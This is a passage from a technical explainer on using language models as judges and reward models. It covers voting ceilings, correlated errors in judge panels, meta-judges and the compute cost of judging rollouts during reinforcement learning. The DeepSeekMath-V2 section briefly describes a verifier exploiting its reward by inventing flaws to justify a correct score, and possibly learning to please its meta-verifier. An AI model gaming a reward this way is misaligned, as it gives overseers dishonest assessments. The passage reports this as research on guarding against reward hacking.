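Voting didn't save computation either. For judgments of similar length, 32 calls to the small judge use 32 × 27 = 864 billion parameters for every token the large model writes. The large model uses fewer than 671 billion per token, because its mixture-of-experts design activates only some of its parameters. The small judge does need less memory, about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 1.3 terabytes for the large model. Voting therefore suits a developer whose hardware can't hold the large model.

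Shuffling adds a smaller amount of compute. The team changes the order of the answers before each sample to cancel any preference for a position. Each new order changes the prompt, so the judge has to process the answers again instead of reusing its earlier computation.

### Why voting has a ceiling

The simplest case is a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p on a particular item. With an odd number of votes k, the majority is correct if more than half of the samples are:

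P(majority correct) = sum of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k votes are correct. If p is 0.8 and there are three votes, all three are correct with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so the majority is correct with probability 0.896. If p is 0.2, that probability is 0.104. As more votes are added, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it.

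Real items vary in difficulty. Suppose the judge is correct with probability 0.8 on 80% of items and with probability 0.2 on the other 20%.

| Votes | Accuracy on the 80% | Accuracy on the 20% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 78.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Going from one vote to five adds 8.5 points, and going from five to nine adds only 2.3. Accuracy cannot exceed 80%, because that is the share of items on which the judge is right more often than not. We can't infer this ceiling from the average accuracy of one vote, which is 0.68. If we used that average as the probability for every item, the formula would predict 81% with five votes and nearly 100% with enough votes.

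The same model helps explain why greedy decoding did so well for DeepSeek-GRM. A judge that always gave its most likely verdict would reach the 80% ceiling in one call. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. This will often, though not always, produce the most likely verdict, and when it does, voting adds little.

Voting can make training worse on the 20% of items below the threshold. A single vote still gives the policy accurate feedback on these items a fifth of the time, but nine votes reduce that to 2%, so the policy is consistently rewarded according to the wrong verdict. A developer can estimate the highest accuracy voting can reach by having the judge grade a few hundred labelled items several times each and counting the items on which most verdicts are correct.

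### Repeated errors in agentic tasks

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on research reports and the work of coding agents. The judge decides whether an output meets one specific requirement, called a rubric. People labelled all 2,458 examples. The coding records average 49,400 tokens, and the relevant evidence may be spread across many steps.

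The team tested voting with six judge models on a fifth of the examples. On research reports, voting added about one point at most. On coding, the best gain was 4.5 points, and most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. Using nine votes on coding raised the scores of five judges by 0.6 to 4.0 points over a single vote, but lowered the score of the sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, by 3.6 points.

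To explain the drop, Peng and colleagues split the coding rubrics by whether GPT-OSS-120B judged them correctly in most of nine runs. It did so for 80.2% of them. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine.

The final zero follows from how the team formed the groups. A rubric is in the second group only if most of its nine verdicts are wrong, so a majority vote over those nine is always wrong. The 10.5% is more informative because it means the judge gave the wrong verdict about nine times in ten on a fifth of the rubrics.

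Gemini 3.1 Pro made an error as a judge that could repeat in this way. The rubric required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and the judge passed the edit because it treated the new file as already known. The judge is likely to make this mistake again as long as it interprets the rule that way.

The 3.6-point drop is uncertain because the coding sample has only about 170 rubrics. If the proportion of unmet rubrics is the same as in the full benchmark, the agents failed to meet about 29 of them. The score gives equal weight to met and unmet rubrics and averages over four categories, so changing one verdict among those 29 could move the score by nearly 2 points.

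Extra calls helped more when the team used them to check rubrics separately. Putting five coding rubrics into one call, instead of one rubric per call, lowered several judges' scores by 20 to 35 points. A developer with five rubrics and five calls should therefore check each rubric once before considering repeated votes on all five together. On research reports, combining rubrics had smaller and mixed effects.

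### Panels of different models

Different models might make different mistakes, so a panel of them could exceed the accuracy ceiling of any one judge. The gain depends on how often the judges are wrong on the same items, which we can measure with the correlation ρ between their errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always make them together.

Suppose each of k judges has error rate ε, and each pair of judges has error correlation ρ. Laddha and colleagues give the variance of the panel's average error as:

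variance = ε(1 − ε)/k × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With m independent judges, the variance would be ε(1 − ε)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, this equals k. When ρ is above 0, it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

Repeated samples from one judge have correlated errors too, because some items are harder for it than others. In the 80/20 example, ρ is 0.26, so five votes are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that number above 3.8.

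*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%.

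People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. Such readings can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It did no better on RewardBench, where judges compare answers much as they would in training: it was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, while its best member scored 95.5%. Finding the best member requires some labelled data, but Kohli found that using labels to weight the votes by accuracy hardly improved the panel.

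Longer reasoning didn't make the judges more independent either. When all nine reasoned step by step about the sentence pairs, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Developers therefore can't assume that the gains from longer reasoning and from a larger panel will add up.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so their ten votes were worth only 3.51 independent votes. The paper also compared several panels on the same pairs of answers from RewardBench and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The first two numerical columns below are for RewardBench.

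| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Effective votes | Majority vote, RewardBench | Majority vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.77 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 3.83 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three strongest models come from different developers, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench. They still beat the mixed panel there because each was very accurate. Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of votes doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On the safety data, the three models averaged only 71% accuracy, and the mixed panel did better. Mixing strong and weak judges may therefore help most where the strong ones are only slightly more accurate.

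A panel adds even less when its judges can see the correct answer. In SLMJURY, Laddha and colleagues had judges compare solutions with a reference, then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best judges. The best jury reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone. The standard error was about 0.12 points, so the difference could easily be chance. In every configuration the team tested, judges that debated and revised their verdicts did worse than the strongest judge alone.

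A panel of judges may help more with rubric checking. Peng and colleagues report an average error overlap of only 20.6% between GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both judges made, an error rate of 13% implies a correlation of about 0.24 between their errors. The three judges would then be equivalent to about two independent votes.

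When a panel gives numerical scores, a judge that fails completely can also distort the average. If four judges score an answer 8, 8, 7 and 8, and a formatting error causes a fifth judge's score to be recorded as 0, the average drops to 6.2 but the median remains 8. For judges that score several qualities at once, *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) recommends the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores. It stays close to the majority as long as fewer than half of the judges fail.

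The method had its largest advantages when Acharya and colleagues deliberately added severe errors to the scores. Naturally occurring formatting failures affected 0.6% of judgments on one dataset and 3.4% on another, though the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts. Averaging works better when the errors are ordinary random noise. It also keeps the finer scale that makes summed scores useful in GRPO, whereas the median of five whole-number scores is always a whole number. For most panels, discarding outputs that don't parse and averaging the rest may be enough.

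### Reading the score from token probabilities

A cheaper way to get a finer score uses information that the judge computes anyway. Instead of recording only the score that the judge picks, the developer can weight each possible score by the probability the judge gave it:

expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to scores of 6, 7 and 8 for one answer. Its expected score is 7.3. A second answer with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has an expected score of 6.8. Greedy decoding would give both a 7, so the expected score breaks a tie without generating any more text. For a pairwise judge, the equivalent is the probability of choosing the first answer.

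This can replace only part of what voting does. A sampled score varies for two reasons:

variance of the score = variance between critiques + average variance within a critique

The second part comes from picking the score token at random after the critique, and using the expected score removes it. The first part remains, because a different critique might have covered a different error. After a judge has written a page arguing that an answer is wrong, it may put nearly all the probability on a low score, so the expected score will differ little from a sampled one.

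Liu and colleagues used token probabilities to weight eight votes from their pairwise judge, which raised its average from 67.6 to 68.1. Both figures use eight samples, so the experiment doesn't show how well a single critique with an expected score would do. One greedy call to the same judge scored 67.8, so weighted voting gained 0.3 points over it with eight times as many judgments.

To calculate an expected score, the developer needs the judge's token probabilities, which are easy to get when running an open model. Some models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and "0", so the probability of "1" covers both scores. A scale of 1 to 9 avoids this problem. Reading the probabilities takes almost no extra compute, so a developer can calculate the expected score for every critique and average over as many critiques as the compute budget allows.

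## Meta-judges that filter critiques

Plain voting gives a critique that misreads an answer the same weight as one that finds a real error. A meta-judge grades the critiques so that a developer can drop the weak ones before the vote. With DeepSeek-GRM, adding this filter improved accuracy more than voting alone did. Other teams use a meta-judge mainly while training the judge, which can avoid the extra compute of running it while training the policy.

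### How DeepSeek's filter chooses the voters

Liu and colleagues trained a separate meta reward model to predict whether a judgment reached the right verdict. It is a scalar model with the same base as the judge, Gemma-2-27B. For each judgment it returns a number z, which the sigmoid turns into a probability p. Its training loss is the binary cross-entropy:

p = σ(z)

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

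Here y is 1 if the judgment scored the labelled best answer above all the others, and 0 if it didn't. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the verdict was right and 2.30 if it was wrong. Because y depends only on the verdict, a critique with false reasoning still counts as good if its verdict is right. Some of the training judgments came from DeepSeek-GRM itself, so the data resembled the judgments the filter would later grade.

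At judgment time, the filter ranks the k judgments and only the top half vote. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and the judge writes eight critiques:

| Critique | Score for A | Score for B | Filter's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.12 |

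Five of the eight critiques favour B, and B wins the plain vote by 55 to 51. Among the top four, A wins by 28 to 25. The filter reverses the result even though it keeps one wrong critique. A second mistake could erase A's lead, though. If critiques 3 and 5 swapped probabilities, the vote would tie at 27–27.

One of the team's examples has two JavaScript functions, only one of which is correct. In one judgment, the judge criticized both functions and gave each an 8. In two others, it scored the correct function higher, by 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. The filter sensibly ranked the tied judgment lowest, giving it a z of −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. But the correct function already won without the filter, with a total score of 27 to 20.

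### Eight filtered critiques against 32 unfiltered

The table shows accuracy for different numbers of critiques and voters. The last row is an ordinary scalar reward model with the same base.

| Critiques written | Critiques that vote | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | all | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 8 | best 4 | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
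| 32 | all | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 32 | best 16 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| 32 | best 8 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| 32 | best 1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| none (scalar model) | – | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

Eight filtered critiques score one point higher than 32 unfiltered ones. Eight votes improve on a single greedy call by 2.1 points with filtering, compared with 0.7 points without it.

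The gain from filtering is uneven. With eight critiques, filtering slightly lowers the score on RMB. On the part of PPE with checkable answers, about 60% of the improvement comes from IFEval, one of five subsets. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and accuracy on it rises from 61.6 to 69.9. Accuracy on mathematics stays at 68.7.

The average barely changes between 8 and 16 voters, but with fewer critiques voting, accuracy rises on the checkable answers and falls on RMB. Both scores move towards the scalar model's. Part of the gain may therefore come from the filter judging the answers directly and favouring critiques that reach the same verdict. If so, adding a scalar model's score to the judge's votes might give some of the same improvement, which would be worth testing before building a filter.

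### Reading critiques costs arithmetic but little time

The filter reads each critique and writes nothing. Suppose the prompt and answers total 2,000 tokens and each critique has 500. A 27-billion-parameter model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so each judgment takes about 135 trillion. The filter is the same size and needs the prompt and answers as well as the critique, so it also performs about 135 trillion operations per judgment. Filtering therefore doubles the arithmetic. (This assumes that neither model can reuse its reading of the answers, because DeepSeek-GRM shuffles them each time.)

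Filtering adds little waiting time, because writing a critique takes about 500 sequential steps and the filter takes only one. Using eight filtered critiques is more accurate than using 32 unfiltered ones, and it takes about 2,160 trillion operations and 4,000 written tokens instead of 4,320 trillion operations and 16,000 tokens.

Sixteen unfiltered critiques would take about as much computation as eight filtered ones and would probably score between 70.6 and 71.0, so the filter is the better use of that computation. However, the filter needs another 54 gigabytes of memory for a second set of parameters.

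### When a filter can rescue a verdict

A filter can only choose among the critiques the judge has written, so if all of them reach the wrong verdict, the result is wrong whichever ones it keeps. Even a perfect filter that keeps half of the critiques can produce the right verdict by majority vote only if more than a quarter of the original critiques support that verdict.

On the hard items in the earlier voting example, each critique is right with probability 0.2. If eight critiques vote by verdict instead of adding scores, a strict majority is right about 1% of the time. A perfect filter that keeps four critiques produces a correct majority if at least three of the eight are right, which happens 20% of the time. If it keeps only the best critique, the result is correct if any of the eight is right, which happens 83% of the time. This may also be part of why the strictest setting did best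 on PPE's checkable answers, where the judge was often wrong. But keeping only one critique makes the result depend on it, and a real filter sometimes ranks the wrong one first.

For an imperfect filter, let a be the share of right critiques that it keeps and b the share of wrong ones. Then:

ratio of right to wrong after filtering = ratio before filtering × a/b

In the eight-critique example, the ratio of right to wrong critiques starts at 3 to 5. The filter keeps all three right critiques and one of the five wrong ones, so a/b is 5 and the ratio becomes 3 to 1. A filter that accepts the same mistakes as the judge has an a/b of about 1, which is no better than discarding critiques at random. If a/b is below 1, the filter increases the share of wrong critiques.

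The filter's errors therefore have to differ from the judge's, and a shared base model makes that less likely. On PPE's coding pairs, the judge's accuracy with eight critiques was at chance, and the filter raised it only from 50.0 to 51.3. The scalar model with the same base scored 68.8, so a model of this size can evidently learn something useful from the code, but the filter added little of it to the vote.

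### Grading critiques while training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is the earliest of three designs that use grades for critiques to train the judge. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers prompts, judges the answers and compares its own judgments. It writes seven answers per prompt and 11 judgments of each answer. The method picks the answer whose scores vary most, has the model compare the judgments of that answer in pairs, and converts the wins into Elo ratings. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments form a preference pair for training the judge.

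Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday prompts, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without judge training reached 35.5%. Judge training stopped after the second round, and the lead was only 0.6 points after the third, so it is hard to know how much of the final 4-point difference came from the meta-judge.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied the idea to mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. In the initial training, it earned a reward for matching an expert's score. A verifier can exploit this on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the reason. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to reproduce those grades. The verifier's new reward was a product:

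reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's grade

The format term is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. An output with a correct score but an invented flaw used to receive a reward of 1, and now receives 0 if the meta-verifier detects the invented flaw.

Training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 but didn't change the accuracy of its proof scores, which serve as the reward. The meta-verifier itself measured the improvement, so some of it may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly.

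Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and whenever it reports a problem, a vote among several meta-assessments decides whether the problem is real. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets a score of 1. Experts label the remaining proofs, or the team discards them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the resulting labels matched expert judgment well.

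This procedure can avoid the ceiling on majority voting because one real gap invalidates a proof, even if most analyses miss it. Suppose each of eight independent analyses has a 25% chance of catching a gap. A majority would catch it 3% of the time, while at least two would catch it 63% of the time. Two are enough if the rule requires two confirmations and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address a similar weakness in pairwise judges, which can pick the better of two answers by luck. Their meta-judge, MetaCritic, has two parts. One writes a list of key points that a good critique of the two answers should cover, and the other marks each point as correctly covered, missing or incorrect. The critique's quality score is:

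quality = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missing + 2 × incorrect)

With three points correct, one missing and one incorrect, the quality score is 6/9 = 0.67. With three correct and two missing, it is 6/8 = 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge receives this score as a bonus only if its verdict is right, so a good critique can't make up for a wrong verdict. When every sampled verdict for a pair is wrong, GRPO gets no training signal. In that case, the judge revises one of its critiques. It sees the marked key points but not the correct verdict, and a successful revision replaces the original.

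MetaCritic first learned from 12,000 human critiques. The judge trained on those items and on 48,000 pairs that had only a preference label. EnGRICH raised the average score over seven benchmarks, compared with training on verdicts alone, from 65.9 to 69.2 for a judge with 4 billion parameters and from 67.4 to 70.3 for one with 12 billion. When the larger judge was trained without the quality bonus, GPT-5.5 rated the critiques unreliable for 25.8% of its correct verdicts, compared with 17.1% with the bonus.

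The team also used the larger judge to train a small policy for 100 steps. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 15.2 to 21.4. With a judge trained on verdicts alone, it reached 19.2.

### Who pays, and when

With DeepSeek's filter, the developer who trains the policy must run the filter on every critique of every rollout. One pass at *DeepSeekMath*'s scale involves about 9.2 million grades, so if the judge wrote eight critiques per grade, the filter would have to process about 74 million. With EnGRICH, the judge's developer runs MetaCritic only while training the judge on 60,000 pairs. Anyone who later uses the judge gets the better critiques without running MetaCritic.

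The proof system uses extra compute at both stages. Its policy writes a proof and an assessment of that proof, and the reward weights the proof at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24. The verifier grades both, so each rollout needs a verification of the proof and a meta-verification of the assessment.

A filter can be worth the extra compute it uses each time the judge runs. It needs only the text of the critiques, so a developer can add one to a judge whose weights are unavailable. It can also remove mistakes the judge makes when the policy produces new kinds of answers during training. A meta-judge used only to train the judge can't do this, because it is no longer running by then.

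### Who checks the meta-judge?

A meta-judge is a language model, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as a judge. Adding another model to check the meta-judge doesn't solve this, because that model can make them too.

The self-judging Llama model provides some support for this regress objection. As a judge it favoured long answers, and as a meta-judge it favoured long judgments. The team had to discard pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long, and to correct for a preference based on the order of the judgments. They could do this because they already knew about both biases, but the meta-judge would have passed an unknown bias on to the judge.

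Labels from outside the system can stop the regress. DeepSeek's filter was trained on preference labels and the proof meta-verifier on expert grades. These labels have to cover the material the judge will evaluate. When Li and colleagues stopped updating MetaCritic's list-writer after its initial training on human critiques, the larger judge's average fell from 70.3 to 66.7, below the 67.4 it reached with no meta-judge. The full method keeps training the list-writer on preference labels for the broader data.

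Another reply is that checking a critique may be easier than writing one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, with 32 people and 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Accuracy on high-school mathematics was 66.3% for people who answered directly, 82.5% for those who first compared two earlier answers, and 90.6% for those who also read two critiques of those answers.

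People at the later stages benefited from more accumulated work, so a fairer comparison holds total effort constant. With equal effort, a majority vote over critiques reached 86.6%, which reduces the advantage of reviewing critiques to 4 points, or fewer than three questions. In the other four subjects, the advantage was between 0 and 2.6 points.

Two small general-purpose models did much worse. Given one right critique and one wrong one, Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 46.5% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 55.7%, about what picking a critique at random would give. When both critiques were wrong, they found the right answer only 4.8% and 1.6% of the time. Training may help, since Shao and colleagues observed that models need fewer examples to learn to check reported problems than to learn to find them.

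A critique is easiest to check when it makes a specific claim, such as that step 4 of a proof divides by zero, because the meta-judge only has to look at step 4. If the critique reports no errors, the meta-judge has to search the whole proof, which is the judge's original task. The proof-labelling procedure sends only reported problems to meta-verification, so a flawed proof still gets a perfect score if every analysis misses its flaws.

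## The cost of judging every rollout during training

A judge that takes several seconds per verdict is hardly a problem on a benchmark of a few thousand answers. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a grade for every rollout at every step, and the optimiser can't update the policy until the grades arrive. The judge therefore adds computation and can also leave the rest of the hardware idle, and reducing the idle time doesn't necessarily reduce the computation.

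### A formula for one training step

The cost of grading the rollouts in one step is:

cost = prompts × rollouts per prompt × votes × (tokens read + tokens written) × cost per token

Here "votes" means the number of judgments per rollout, and the cost per token can be in operations or dollars.

Suppose the policy and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, and each training step uses 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. For each rollout, the judge reads 1,500 tokens (500 for the prompt and 1,000 for the answer) and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 16 billion operations.

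All votes on a rollout start from the same 1,500 tokens, so the judge can read this shared prefix once and reuse the result. With 32 votes, the total is 1,500 + 32 × 1,000 = 33,500 tokens per rollout. If the judge reread the prefix for every vote, the total would be 32 × 2,500 = 80,000 tokens.

| Grader | Tokens per rollout | Operations per rollout | Operations per step | Share of the policy's own computation |
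|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 1,500 | 24 trillion | 25 quadrillion | 25% |
| One reasoned judgment | 2,500 | 40 trillion | 41 quadrillion | 42% |
| 32 votes, shared prefix | 33,500 | 536 trillion | 549 quadrillion | 558% |

For the last column, the policy needs 24 trillion operations to read the prompt and write the answer. Training on those tokens takes about 72 trillion more. This includes running the model over them again and working out how to change each parameter, and the second step takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the first. The policy's total is 96 trillion operations per rollout. One reasoned judgment adds less than half that much computation, but 32 votes add more than five times as much.

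*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a judge for agents that operate computers, lists prices we can use to convert tokens into money. For an open model of about 9 billion parameters, it lists $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written. At those prices, one reasoned judgment per rollout costs about 27 cents per step, or $213 over 800 steps. With 32 votes, the run costs about $5,300. At the prices listed for GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, the same two runs would cost about $1,900 and $53,000. Written tokens account for nearly all of the cost, so a shared prefix saves little once the judge writes at length.

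### Why the gap in time is larger

In the table, a reasoned judgment takes 1.7 times as many operations as a scalar score. The difference in time is much larger, because the GPU (the chip that runs the model) fetches 16 gigabytes of parameters for each of the 1,000 tokens the judge writes, while the scalar model reads its 1,500 tokens in a single pass.

The next table gives estimated minimum times on one GPU; real systems are slower. The estimates are based on 1,000 trillion operations and 3.35 terabytes of memory traffic per second, roughly the limits of Nvidia's H800. The KV cache is taken to be 131 kilobytes per token, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

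| Rollouts on the GPU | Scalar head | One reasoned judgment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 seconds | 4.9 seconds | about 200 |
| 8 | 0.19 seconds | 5.6 seconds | 29 |
| 64 | 1.5 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 7 |

For a single rollout, the reasoned judgment takes about 100 times as long as the scalar model's score. The ratio falls as more rollouts share each fetch of the parameters, but it rises again when the work is spread over more GPUs. With 1,024 rollouts, going from 16 GPUs to 128 reduces each GPU's share from 64 rollouts to 8. This makes the scalar model eight times faster but only halves the time for the reasoned judgment. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Part II*, which presents the training system ROLL Flash, that memory bandwidth also limits how fast the policy writes its own answers, so adding GPUs doesn't make each answer finish sooner.

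Voting can also take longer than one judgment, even though the votes don't depend on one another. If a GPU handles 64 rollouts with 32 votes each, it must generate 2,048 critiques. Running them all at once would eventually take about 268 gigabytes of cache, but an H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the critiques have to run in several waves.

### Pairs, criteria and steps

A pairwise judge further multiplies the compute needed, because comparing every pair in a group of n rollouts takes n(n − 1)/2 calls. The number of calls therefore grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 28 for a group of 8 to 120 for a group of 16.

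| Group size, with 1,024 rollouts per step | Pointwise calls | Pairwise calls | Pairwise calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,024 | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 7,680 | 15,360 |

Each pairwise call is also longer, because the judge reads two answers. In the worked example with groups of 8, it would read 2,500 tokens per call instead of 1,500. If it still wrote 1,000 tokens per call, judging every pair in both orders would take about ten times as many tokens as pointwise judging. Comparing every other rollout with one chosen member of the group takes only 7 calls, but an error in judging that member could affect all the scores.

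Checking several criteria also increases the number of judgments. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) write a weighted list of criteria for each prompt before training starts. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and also scores the answer as a whole. They sample 512 rollouts per step, so ten criteria per prompt would require 5,120 marks and 512 overall scores at each step.

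For agents that work in many steps, a developer may want to grade each step as well as the outcome. With ten steps per rollout, the worked example would need 10,240 judgments. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) argues that calling an external language model at every step is impractical for large-scale training because of the fees and the delay. The delay depends mostly on how many calls can run at once. At half a second per call, 20,000 calls take 2.8 hours one at a time, but 100 seconds if a hundred run together. An outside provider may limit simultaneous calls, while a developer who runs their own judge has to pay for enough GPUs to handle them.

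The text the judge has to read also grows with every step. If each of ten steps adds 500 tokens, a judge that rereads the whole history every time reads 27,500 tokens in total, compared with 5,000 if it caches what it has already read.

### Measured overheads

Weng and colleagues timed training steps with a rule-based reward and with two model judges. The policy ran on 16 H800s and the judge on another 16. The last column below multiplies each step's duration by the number of GPUs, assuming the judge's GPUs served only this run.

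| Grading method | Generating and grading | Everything else | Whole step | Increase | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 154 seconds | 159 seconds | 313 seconds | – | 1.4 |
| Judge, after all rollouts finish | 156 + 247 seconds | 160 seconds | 563 seconds | 79.9% | 5.0 |
| Same judge, overlapping with rollouts | 291 seconds | 158 seconds | 449 seconds | 43.5% | 4.0 |
| Faster judge, overlapping with rollouts | 179 seconds | 158 seconds | 337 seconds | 7.7% | 3.0 |

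Over the 800 steps of the team's main runs, these step times add up to about 70, 125, 100 and 75 hours. These increases count only waiting time. With the faster judge, a step takes 7.7% longer than with a rule, but it occupies more than twice as many GPU-hours because of the second set of GPUs. In their main experiments, Weng and colleagues ran the judge as a service shared by several training runs, which would lower each run's share of the judge's GPU-hours. Their published totals, such as 1,584 GPU-hours for a 30-billion-parameter policy, exclude the judge's GPU-hours.

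Grading can take a much smaller share of each step. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on 32 H800s, with 1,024 rollouts per step and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Grading took 7% of the time, generating the rollouts 71% and training 22%. Grading took 44% in the run by Weng and colleagues where it started only after all the rollouts had finished. The difference probably comes from how much each judge had to do. Weng and colleagues' judge checks a list of criteria and reasons about all but the least important ones. The length of the policy's answers also matters, because longer answers make the step longer, and the same grading time is then a smaller share of it.

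### Grading each rollout as it finishes

In the simplest schedule, the policy finishes all its rollouts, then the judge grades them, and then training begins. Rollouts differ so much in length that many GPUs finish early and sit idle until the longest answer is complete. In Gao and colleagues' tasks, three quarters of the answers had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000.

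ROLL Flash treats each answer as a separate task. When the policy finishes an answer, the system sends it to the judge immediately and gives the free GPU another prompt. By the time the longest answer is complete, the judge has usually graded most of the others, so the training step waits only for the last few judgments.

Overlapping can hide at most the shorter of the two stages:

time for generating and grading ≥ the longer of generating time and grading time

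In Weng and colleagues' first judged run, generating answers took 156 seconds and grading them took 247, for a total of 403. Overlapping the two perfectly would have cut the total to 247 seconds, and the team got it down to 291. Part of the 44-second gap probably comes from the start of the step, when the judge has no finished answers to grade. This judge was slower than the policy, so better scheduling couldn't have removed most of its delay. The faster judge added only 25 seconds to the 154 seconds that generation took with rule-based grading.

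Early grading can also shorten generation when a system discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. Such groups give GRPO no training signal, but the system can identify them only after grading. In one test by Lu and colleagues, each step needed 8 useful prompts with 8 answers each. The system ran up to 16 extra prompts in parallel, graded answers as they arrived, and stopped when it had enough useful prompts. Average generation time fell from 125 seconds to 37.

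That result combines early grading with extra prompts and early stopping, so it doesn't measure the effect of overlap alone. The combination shortens the step, but it can add work for a judge that already uses a lot of compute. With 24 prompts running, the judge may have to grade 192 rollouts, three times the 64 that the system keeps.

Asynchronous training goes further by letting the policy train on answers from a slightly older version of itself. Generation and training run on separate GPUs, with a buffer of finished rollouts between them. Grading can then take longer without stopping the optimiser, as long as the judge keeps up on average. Weng and colleagues' slower judge took 247 seconds per step and everything else took about 313, so in principle the judge could keep up with a pipeline that updated the policy every 313 seconds.

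The drawback of this method is that it trains on answers from older versions of the policy. ROLL Flash limits how many versions old the policy that started an answer may be. With 24 GPUs for training and 16 for generation, a limit of one version raised throughput by 28% over ordinary synchronous training, and a limit of two raised it by 64%. Higher limits didn't raise it further. Accuracy after training was close to that of the synchronous runs, even with a limit of eight. Lu and colleagues ran these tests on mathematics problems, so they show that slightly outdated answers can be harmless, but they don't measure how well the buffer keeps a slow judge from delaying training.

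### Where to put the judge

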